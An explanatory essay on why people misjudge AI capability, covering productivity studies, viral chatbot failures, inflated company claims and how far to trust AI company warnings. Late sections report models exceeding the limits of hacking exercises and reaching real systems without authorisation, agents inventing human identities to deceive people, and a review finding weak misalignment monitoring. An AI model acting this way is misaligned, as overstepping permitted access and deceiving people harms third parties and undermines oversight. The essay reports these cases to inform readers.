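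METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that forbade it. Another said "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", explaining that the same work would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and had trouble timing people who worked on something else while an agent ran.

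The 2025 slowdown therefore doesn't describe current tools. Both the models and the way people work with them have changed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. He estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher there could produce. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

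Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI. Those time estimates came from AI models, so they warrant some caution.

People may have kept misjudging how much AI helps them even after it stopped slowing them down. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the time, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the speedup overstates the benefit. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's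 trial was measuring a slowdown among a different group of developers.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking this is because its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could check the public output of only two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

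METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that Claude Code cut the time seven staff members needed for tasks they gave it in January by factors of roughly 1.5 to 13. The analysis treats those factors as a rough upper limit on the real gain, because people choose to give agents the tasks agents do fastest.

Ordinary users also overestimate how much time AI saves them, even on trivial tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people in total, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions, AI made people about ten seconds slower. Participants accurately judged their speed without AI, but they expected a task with AI to take 43 seconds, when it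 took 86. They spent more than half of that time writing or pasting in the request.

The third experiment by Yu and colleagues counts against the idea that familiarity with AI automatically makes people better judges of it. The researchers had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and overestimated the time it saved by more. These effects lasted at least for the rest of the session, but the researchers did not follow people over months of use.

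### Letting people try a model

If lack of experience explains why people doubt AI, a good demonstration should change their minds. Few experiments address this, and most of them involved old models or measured something other than beliefs about capability.

The closest experiment dates from April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) assigned 220 people to either a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or no conversation. Those who chatted became less afraid of the chatbot and enjoyed it more, but they also became more critical of its abilities. They became less afraid of AI in medicine too, but their views of AI in more abstract areas and their hopes for what it could do for society barely changed.

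Direct experience lowered people's estimate of AI in this case, and the lower estimate might have been correct for GPT-3.5. We can't infer from this how an afternoon with a 2026 agent would change people's estimates. The results also cover only immediate reactions, and a person's view might be quite different a month later.

People can use a strong system without discovering what it can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants tried AI agents on simple tasks and found them valuable, but worked out what the agents could do only by trial and error. Some thought they had to give an agent one step at a time, so they typed in the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole job. Someone who did this at a demonstration could leave thinking that agents can only handle small jobs.

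Other studies are related but don't answer the question. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concerns about AI varied with whether they had used a chatbot, but people choose whether to use one, so users and non-users may already have had different concerns. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a large shift in views among people who attended a talk at Harvard, but the talk was about risk, and hearing an argument is different from trying a model.

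There is even less evidence about policymakers. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought researchers to a congressional office building to give live demonstrations. It described the event in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*. Such an event shows that members of Congress and their staff can get hands-on experience, but measuring its effect would require asking visitors about AI before and after, and putting the same questions to similar people who did not attend.

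A randomised experiment measured how American state legislators responded to emails about AI. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), stories engaged legislators as much as factual information did. A legislator can find a story engaging without changing their mind about what AI can do, so the effect of a strong current model on lawmakers' beliefs, or on their support for regulation, remains largely unmeasured.

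### Who underrates AI and who overrates it

None of these experiments gave the same test to AI company staff and the general public, so any conclusion about the two groups depends on what each usually sees.

| Error | Likely effect on the public | Likely effect on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Giving mistakes more weight than successes | Underrate AI | Underrate AI, unless they see far more successes |
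| Expecting AI to find the same things hard as people do | Underrate it on hard tasks after an easy failure | Overrate it on easy tasks after a hard success |
| Preferring one's own judgment | Underrate AI's advice | Underrate it in their own field |
| Overestimating time saved | Overrate AI | Overrate AI |

The experiment with diagrams found no clear sign of the second error in people's bids, so it would be unwise to attribute much of the perception gap to it yet. The error could still produce much of the gap without either group being careless. If people judge AI as they would judge a person, an office worker who sees a chatbot misread a clock may conclude that it can't be trusted with a contract, and a mathematician who sees it prove a famous conjecture may assume that it can organise a conference.

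There is stronger evidence for the error about time saved, and this error matters more for insiders because they rely on AI for so much of their work. Beliefs about time saved were also the largest reason the August survey implied faster growth for Anthropic's staff than for the public. METR's developers took about 50% longer than they thought they had. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same proportion, a task they believed took 25% of the usual time would really take about 37%. That would still be a large saving, but nobody knows whether an error measured with early-2025 tools applies to people who supervise several agents at once.

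## Publicised failures and company claims of success

In an experiment, researchers decide which of an AI's answers people see. Elsewhere, journalists, company press offices and people who post screenshots make that choice, and none of them picks answers at random. Answers spread when they are hilarious or astonishing, and people rarely share routine successes, such as a chatbot correctly reformatting an address list.

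### Ten funny errors from a billion answers

Suppose people have a billion chatbot exchanges a day and 2% go wrong. A better model then cuts the failure rate to 0.2%. Suppose also that one failure in 100,000 is funny enough to post, and that a feed of AI mishaps has room for ten posts a day.

| Invented figures, per day | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Failures | 20 million | 2 million |
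| Failures that someone posts | 200 | 20 |
| Failures in the feed | 10 | 10 |

The new model fails a tenth as often, but the feed looks the same because there would be enough failures to fill it at any rate down to 0.1%. A full feed is almost certain at either model's failure rate, so it is little help in telling which rate is correct. If the screenshots are genuine, they prove that such errors happen, but not how often.

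Selected successes mislead in the same way. A company that announces solutions to ten open problems in mathematics may have tried 20 problems with an AI that succeeds half the time, or 1,000 with an AI that succeeds 1% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same problem can also make a weak system look strong. An AI with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

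The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", meaning that the total number of attempts is missing.

### Rocks, glue and the letter R

In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing summaries that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, describes a customised language model tied to its search rankings and meant to show only what the top results supported. Almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and one of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished, while the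 glue suggestion came from a discussion forum.

These mistakes showed that a system can summarise its source faithfully and still give absurd advice, and that Google had not caught this in testing before a national launch. They are weak evidence about the best chatbots of 2024, which worked differently. A stronger model might have spotted the jokes, but Google published no comparison.

Google also reported that its summaries broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the queries where they appeared. At that rate, a billion such queries could still produce about 140 violations. The figure covers only harmful or offensive material, not ordinary inaccuracies. Google said the summaries were as accurate as an older search feature but gave no figure. It also said that many of the worst screenshots, including one about smoking while pregnant, were fake.

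Another popular test is to ask a chatbot how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on a large set of such questions. The strongest, GPT-4o, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time, so someone who tried ten words could expect about one mistake. Counting errors had little to do with how a word split into tokens, the chunks of text that language models read, although the usual explanation is that models can't see the letters inside a token, which often contains several. Longer words and higher counts mattered more. The models were much worse at saying where in a word a letter last appeared, averaging 32%.

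Uzan and Pinter had to leave out several leading models because the companies that make them don't disclose how the models split words, but stronger models had the weakness too. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the "strawberry" question correctly when asked directly, but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on variations such as misspelled words. Those examples were also selected from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they don't give a failure rate.

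The same work presents evidence that companies trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a correct answer no longer shows that a model can count letters. Once a test question becomes famous, people can no longer rely on it to tell whether AI has improved.

### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Videos soon appeared of people asking voice assistants the same question.

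ChatGPT's voice mode was still running on a model from the GPT-4o era, but newer models also failed. *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, reports that ChatGPT-5.2 and two versions of Claude Sonnet got the question wrong when it was typed in. The blogger tried them after watching one of the clips and suspecting that the old model was the cause.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times and had a polling company ask 10,000 people. Only five models answered correctly every time, and 33 never did.

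| Selected respondents | Correct ("drive") |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10 out of 10 |
| People | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 7 out of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 out of 10 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 out of 10 |

Some, but not all, of the strongest models of the day therefore failed. The question is also a poor guide to general ability, since GPT-5 did better than the newer GPT-5.2, and a lightweight older Gemini model got full marks. Wunderlich used each model's default settings and made it choose between two words. A scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* thought most failures came from small models or from models with their reasoning switched off. The human score is also somewhat doubtful, because people clicking through an online poll may not read carefully.

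The joke reflects a real weakness, though. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions in which the task is impossible but the details invite a calculation, such as planning how to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. Models failed more often when a question contained more irrelevant numbers. Yet models that had failed a question often answered correctly when asked only about the underlying fact.

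Wu and colleagues deliberately kept questions that a strong model had got wrong, so their results don't mean that AI gets half of everyday questions wrong. They do show that a model can fail to use information it has learned. This is a serious fault in a model used for advice, because a user who doesn't already know the answer may not notice the mistake.

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced its old voice model with one that passes harder questions to the company's best text models. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that this dealt with a limitation executives acknowledged. Willison, who had early access, found the new model very impressive. A day after the release, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* described a new video by Husk, who is known for embarrassing ChatGPT's voice mode. He asked the new model how many times E appears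 in "seventeen", and it answered two instead of four.

Gizmodo conceded that Husk wasn't testing any of the features OpenAI had improved. His followers still saw the same kind of blunder as before, much like the readers of the feed with room for ten. Such blunders also have a far larger audience than coding agents do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, more than 150 million people speak to ChatGPT each week, although some of them only dictate. That is about three times the number who were paying for it that month.

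### "Previously unsolved"

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems.

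The change of wording made a literature search sound like a discovery. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers in which others had already solved the problems. He called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the head of Google DeepMind called it embarrassing, that the post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. GPT-5 had still found papers that Bloom had missed, which he thought was impressive enough without exaggeration.

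The launch of GPT-5 two months earlier was a different kind of disappointment. Altman had promised "PhD-level" intelligence, but Quartz reported that users were posting maps on which GPT-5 had labelled Oklahoma "Gelahbrin". Some of the performance charts in OpenAI's presentation were wrong, and VentureBeat quoted Altman blaming tired staff. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the router that chose between GPT-5's stronger and weaker models was also faulty. Some people probably judged GPT-5 by answers from its weakest version.

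Many commentators concluded that AI had stopped improving. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport called the new model "just fine", better than earlier ones at some things and worse at others. A computer scientist told Goldman that the capacity of single models was "actually saturating".

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. These are about 4.6 and 5.2 doublings, so GPT-5's gain was slightly smaller but in line with the long-term trend. It probably felt much smaller because regular users were already used to the stronger models OpenAI had released in between. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argued at the time that AI had not hit a wall. Progress over the following year proved that view right, but it doesn't excuse the promise of a PhD-level expert.

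### What a computer check establishes

AI's mathematical successes in 2026 held up much better. In the spring an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years. The model found a proof of less than a page using an approach they had not tried, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). In May OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom, who had sharply corrected OpenAI the previous October, called three results, including this one, "a watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research.

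Computers have made it easier for outsiders to trust such results. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom use a checking procedure designed for cases where whoever submits a proof might cheat. People first write the conjecture in Lean and confirm that it says what mathematicians mean by it. The program then compares this statement, and every definition it depends on, with the one in the submission, so nobody can substitute an easier theorem that looks similar. It rejects proofs that rely on any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, it rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each step.

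Checking a proof in Lean shows that it is correct, but not that it is new. If OpenAI had translated October's ten solutions into Lean, they would presumably have passed, but the claim that the problems were "previously unsolved" would still have been false. Outsiders also need to know whether the solution was already in print, how much a mathematician helped, how many attempts failed and what they cost.

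Adamczewski and Bloom designed their own test to get those answers. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures in advance, each important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, without human help and with a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved two and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. A company could have truthfully announced those five results without mentioning the 63 conjectures that remained unsolved.

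The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes more of these tests than the October claim did. Lean's developers certified it, and mathematicians had been looking for a proof since 1859, so Claude can't have found it in an overlooked paper. But Alpöge guided the early work, and one success isn't enough to estimate how often Claude succeeds.

Some mathematicians accept the proofs but question their value. Physics World quotes David Bessis, who argues that a proof only a computer can follow may teach mathematicians little. An engineer at an AI mathematics company told the magazine in May that building new theories was "completely out of reach right now". These objections are reasons not to infer from a proof that AI can do everything a mathematician does, but they don't cast doubt on the theorems.

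### Who gains from praise and ridicule

AI companies need enormous sums, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had botched the launch but also predicted that it would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. The sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED that AI hype depends on investors' and customers' fear of being left behind. Companies' promises attract investment, which then seems to confirm them.

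Companies face some restraints on what they claim. Rivals readily expose false claims, as Google DeepMind's chief did in October 2025, and investors can sue. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* argued that executives who sell a vision they know to be out of reach risk committing securities fraud. But it is hard to prove what an executive knew, and a forecast for 2030 can't be proved wrong until then.

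AI company employees who own shares profit when investors expect more from AI. But in the August survey, Anthropic's staff rated today's AI about the same as the public did. If they were simply promoting the product, they would probably have rated it higher. They could still be inflating their forecasts, which nobody can check yet. Or they could believe what they say partly because they would get rich if it were true. A financial motive isn't necessary to explain why people overestimate AI, though. The open-source developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and they didn't work for an AI company.

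Critics have incentives too. A TikToker whose audience wants to see ChatGPT's blunders has no reason to post its correct answers, and a commentator known for predicting a plateau will get more attention from a bad launch than from a good one. Businesses also profit from other companies' failures. Opper, which sells tools for making AI more reliable, published Wunderlich's car wash test on its website in an article that ends by recommending those tools.

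Dramatic successes and failures make better headlines than modest improvements. White, in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, accuses the media of "uncritically reprinting" the companies' stories, while Obsolete accuses them of inventing a slowdown. Both could be right about different articles. Both pieces are commentaries, so neither can show which fault is more common. That would require a content analysis, in which researchers classify a systematic sample of articles by fixed rules. Even a good content analysis would establish only what outlets published, and researchers would need separate evidence of its effect on readers.

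That evidence is thin. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, notes that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, and concludes that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it. The rise is well documented, but its cause is unclear, because over the same five years people also heard a great deal about lost jobs and data centres. In the June survey, 71% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Laboratory experiments have shown that seeing a strange mistake lowers people's opinion of a chatbot. Millions of views of such mistakes could plausibly lower a whole country's estimate of AI, but we can't infer that from a poll about concern.

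### How far to discount a company's claim

White thinks AI tools can be handy, but she objects to the "yawning gap" between the tools and the stories companies tell about them. This objection is the core of the sceptics' case. Most people can't check a claim about an unreleased model, but they know that the speaker benefits if they believe it, and they have heard grand claims before that came to little. Their own experience of using AI often doesn't support the companies' claims either. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, the Axios column that contrasted a manager with a data scientist, observe that Americans who hear that today's AI will transform their lives look at their own use and wonder what the fuss is about.

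It is reasonable to discount company claims of an advance, but the discounting should stop once a reliable independent check confirms the claim. Suppose a listener thinks that one in five of the advances companies claim is real and the rest are inflated, meaning much smaller than claimed. Suppose also that companies would announce 90% of real advances and 60% of inflated ones. An announcement then multiplies the odds that the advance is real by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 20% to only 27%. If an independent check passes 95% of real advances and 1% of inflated ones, a pass multiplies the odds by 95 and raises the probability from 27% to 97%.

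The numbers are invented, but someone who discounts the check as much as the announcement will badly misjudge the check. After October 2025 it would have been easy but wrong to dismiss every later claim about AI and Erdős problems. According to a Scientific American passage reproduced by Human Progress, much of the progress on them was literature search, but in at least two cases an AI produced an original proof with little human input. Bloom rejected the false claim and accepted the true ones because he judged each on its evidence. But he is an expert who has worked on these problems for years, and most people would have to rely on someone like him.

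Mathematical results are unusually easy to check, but no program can certify that a chatbot gives good advice on a divorce, or that an agent will save an accounts department ten hours a week. It makes sense to keep discounting companies' claims of this kind until someone without a stake has tested the work. Users' testimonials are a poor substitute for such a test, as METR's trial with developers showed.

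## When people believe warnings from AI insiders

An AI company's warning about danger can also be a claim of success. A company that warns that its model could break into banks' computer systems is also saying that the model is very good at hacking. A listener who doubts AI's abilities may hear only another boast. If the warning is true, ignoring it could be a much worse mistake than ignoring an accurate claim about what the model does well.

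### How far a warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a danger is real after someone has warned of it: P(*D*|*W*) = P(*W*|*D*)P(*D*) / [P(*W*|*D*)P(*D*) + P(*W*|*S*)P(*S*)], where *D* means that the danger is real, *S* that there is none, and *W* that someone has given a warning. The warning raises the probability of danger only if P(*W*|*D*) is larger than P(*W*|*S*), meaning that the speaker is more likely to warn when the danger is real. If the speaker would give the same warning either way, hearing it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, even if the speaker is sincere.

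Suppose a listener thinks that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that the company making them would warn about 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the company would warn about 90 dangerous ones and 540 safe ones, so about 14% of its warnings would be correct. An independent tester that warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would warn about 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, so about 47% of its warnings would be correct.

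| Invented figures | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Independent tester | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |

The tester misses twice as many dangerous models as the company, but its warnings are far more informative because it seldom warns about safe ones. If both warn after judging the model independently, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 57%. The tester's agreement adds less if it had only the company's data to work from.

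The listener's starting point matters too. Someone who thinks AI is little more than autocomplete might start at 1%. The company's warning would raise that to 1.5%, and the tester's would raise it to 7.5%. Two people who trust a speaker equally can therefore still disagree after the warning if they started with different views of AI's capability.

A low probability can still be a reason to act. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that people should stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. Homeowners insure against fires that strike well under 1% of homes a year. On that view, even the 14% probability that follows the company's warning would be more than enough reason to act.

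### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text. In its best-known sample, the model wrote a fluent news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a version about a twelfth of the size. It explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

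Headlines reduced this to an AI "too dangerous to release". Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that it was warning them about a model they couldn't study.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so holding back the full model had probably prevented little harm.

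OpenAI's warning was close to a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. It was more accurate about where language models were heading, since later models did make fake reviews and spam cheap to write. But OpenAI hadn't said how much misuse it expected or by when, so nobody could say clearly whether the warning had been right. Holding the model back also cost the company little, because it had no product to sell in 2019.

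### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic's warning of 7 April 2026 was much more specific. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the company announced that Claude Mythos had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also chain several flaws into one attack. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which would use it to secure important software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

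Sceptics suspected that the warning was marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who thought the report "smells overhyped" and paraphrased it as "we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself". Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.

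Some outsiders could evaluate the model, however. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it and called it a step up from earlier models, reporting significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether Mythos Preview could do real damage to well-defended systems.

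The most thorough outside review of the public evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separates finding a flaw from exploiting one, since an attacker has to do both. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people who saw no difference between the two models had been looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests that were too easy to show a difference.

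The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, used Mythos Preview, it reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools at finding problems. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just "hype" and that, if they became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Wiblin put the chance at 50/50. He was answering critics who thought his video about the model had been too alarmist.

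Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June. METR (2026) tried it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and judged the advance roughly on trend, though the tasks were too few and too easy to find the limit of its abilities. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's tests and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Moody (2026) describes agents in these tests inventing human identities to deceive people.

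These incidents make caution about releasing such models look more reasonable, but they don't confirm April's claims about hacking skill, because they concern what a model does without permission. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence either way, since Anthropic restricted the model to prevent one. Still, within about two months outsiders had confirmed one of Anthropic's two main claims and found the other uncertain, a better check than anyone could make of OpenAI's fears about GPT-2.

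### Whether danger sells AI

Cynics see such warnings as advertising. A model that could bring down a power grid sounds as though it could also run a company, and investors will pay for that capability. Flux, an online magazine, suggests that AI companies sacrifice less by talking about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they cause now. Companies may also hope for rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't.

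Warnings don't always scare investors away. Nolan reports that Anthropic's share prospectus mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November. But the warning in the prospectus is almost no evidence about the danger. Investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers would probably insist on including it even if nobody at the company was worried.

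A warning is more informative if the speaker gives something up to make it, because people are less willing to make sacrifices for a warning they don't believe. Suppose a company would delay a profitable product in 40% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. A listener who initially put the chance of danger at 10% would raise it to 31% after a delay, compared with 14% after a warning alone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in October in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed actions that he said had hurt the company commercially, including delaying Mythos, putting strict filters on biological questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's contrary examples included deals for $500 billion worth of computing, an abandoned commitment to slow down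 or stop if Anthropic couldn't show that the risks were under control, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items better. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were expensive but thinks other considerations, not all public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. That weakens the sacrifices as evidence, since a company that has to delay anyway can present the delay as caution. The delay to Mythos was also partly a launch, with a group of prominent companies as its first users.

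Marketing is a poor explanation for warnings from people who have left AI companies. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to criticise it, and he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler now runs an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, so he has a professional interest in the subject, but he doesn't profit from making Anthropic's models sound impressive.

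One resignation is still weak evidence, because large companies employ all sorts of people. Anthropic has more than 5,000 staff. If each had only a one in 1,000 chance of quitting with a public warning even when there was nothing to fear, the chance of at least one such resignation would be over 99%. Resignations would be more informative if there were many of them, if the people resigning had worked on the risk they described, or if they pointed to evidence others could check.

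Academics were warning about AI before most of these resignations. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signers included company heads such as Amodei, but also Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The argument about advertising explains the executives' signatures better than the professors'. But most professors can't examine an unreleased model.

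In November 2026 the same nonprofit organised a statement against Amodei's company, Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) presents it as a challenge to the company's image ahead of the share sale.

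The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible, such as Guillaume Verdon. They all distrust Anthropic, and a few of them run AI companies. Some don't expect AI to kill everyone, so the statement is not a joint warning that it could. The statement gives the public a reason to put less weight on Anthropic's account of its own motives, but it contains no new evidence about how dangerous the models are.

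Companies have also disclosed failures that do not help them sell their products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first search and found it while preparing records for METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers another failure, which lasted eleven months and which Anthropic itself disclosed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further admissions from the document that disclosed this failure, including that agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

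Such admissions are specific and embarrassing, so a company has little reason to invent them. But companies usually choose when to make them. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known many months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki. Outsiders therefore can't judge from disclosed incidents, any more than from viral screenshots, how common such failures are.

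### Testing a company's reassurance

Bayes' rule applies to reassurance too. A company's statement that its models are safe is informative only if the company would have said something else had they been unsafe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers didn't intend (misalignment). It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

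In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

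If the methods would have given much the same result for a misaligned model, the result is little evidence that the models are aligned. Limited capability is a better reason for reassurance, but that reason gets weaker as models become more capable. People who think AI is feeble may accept it too readily because they already believe that AI's capabilities are limited.

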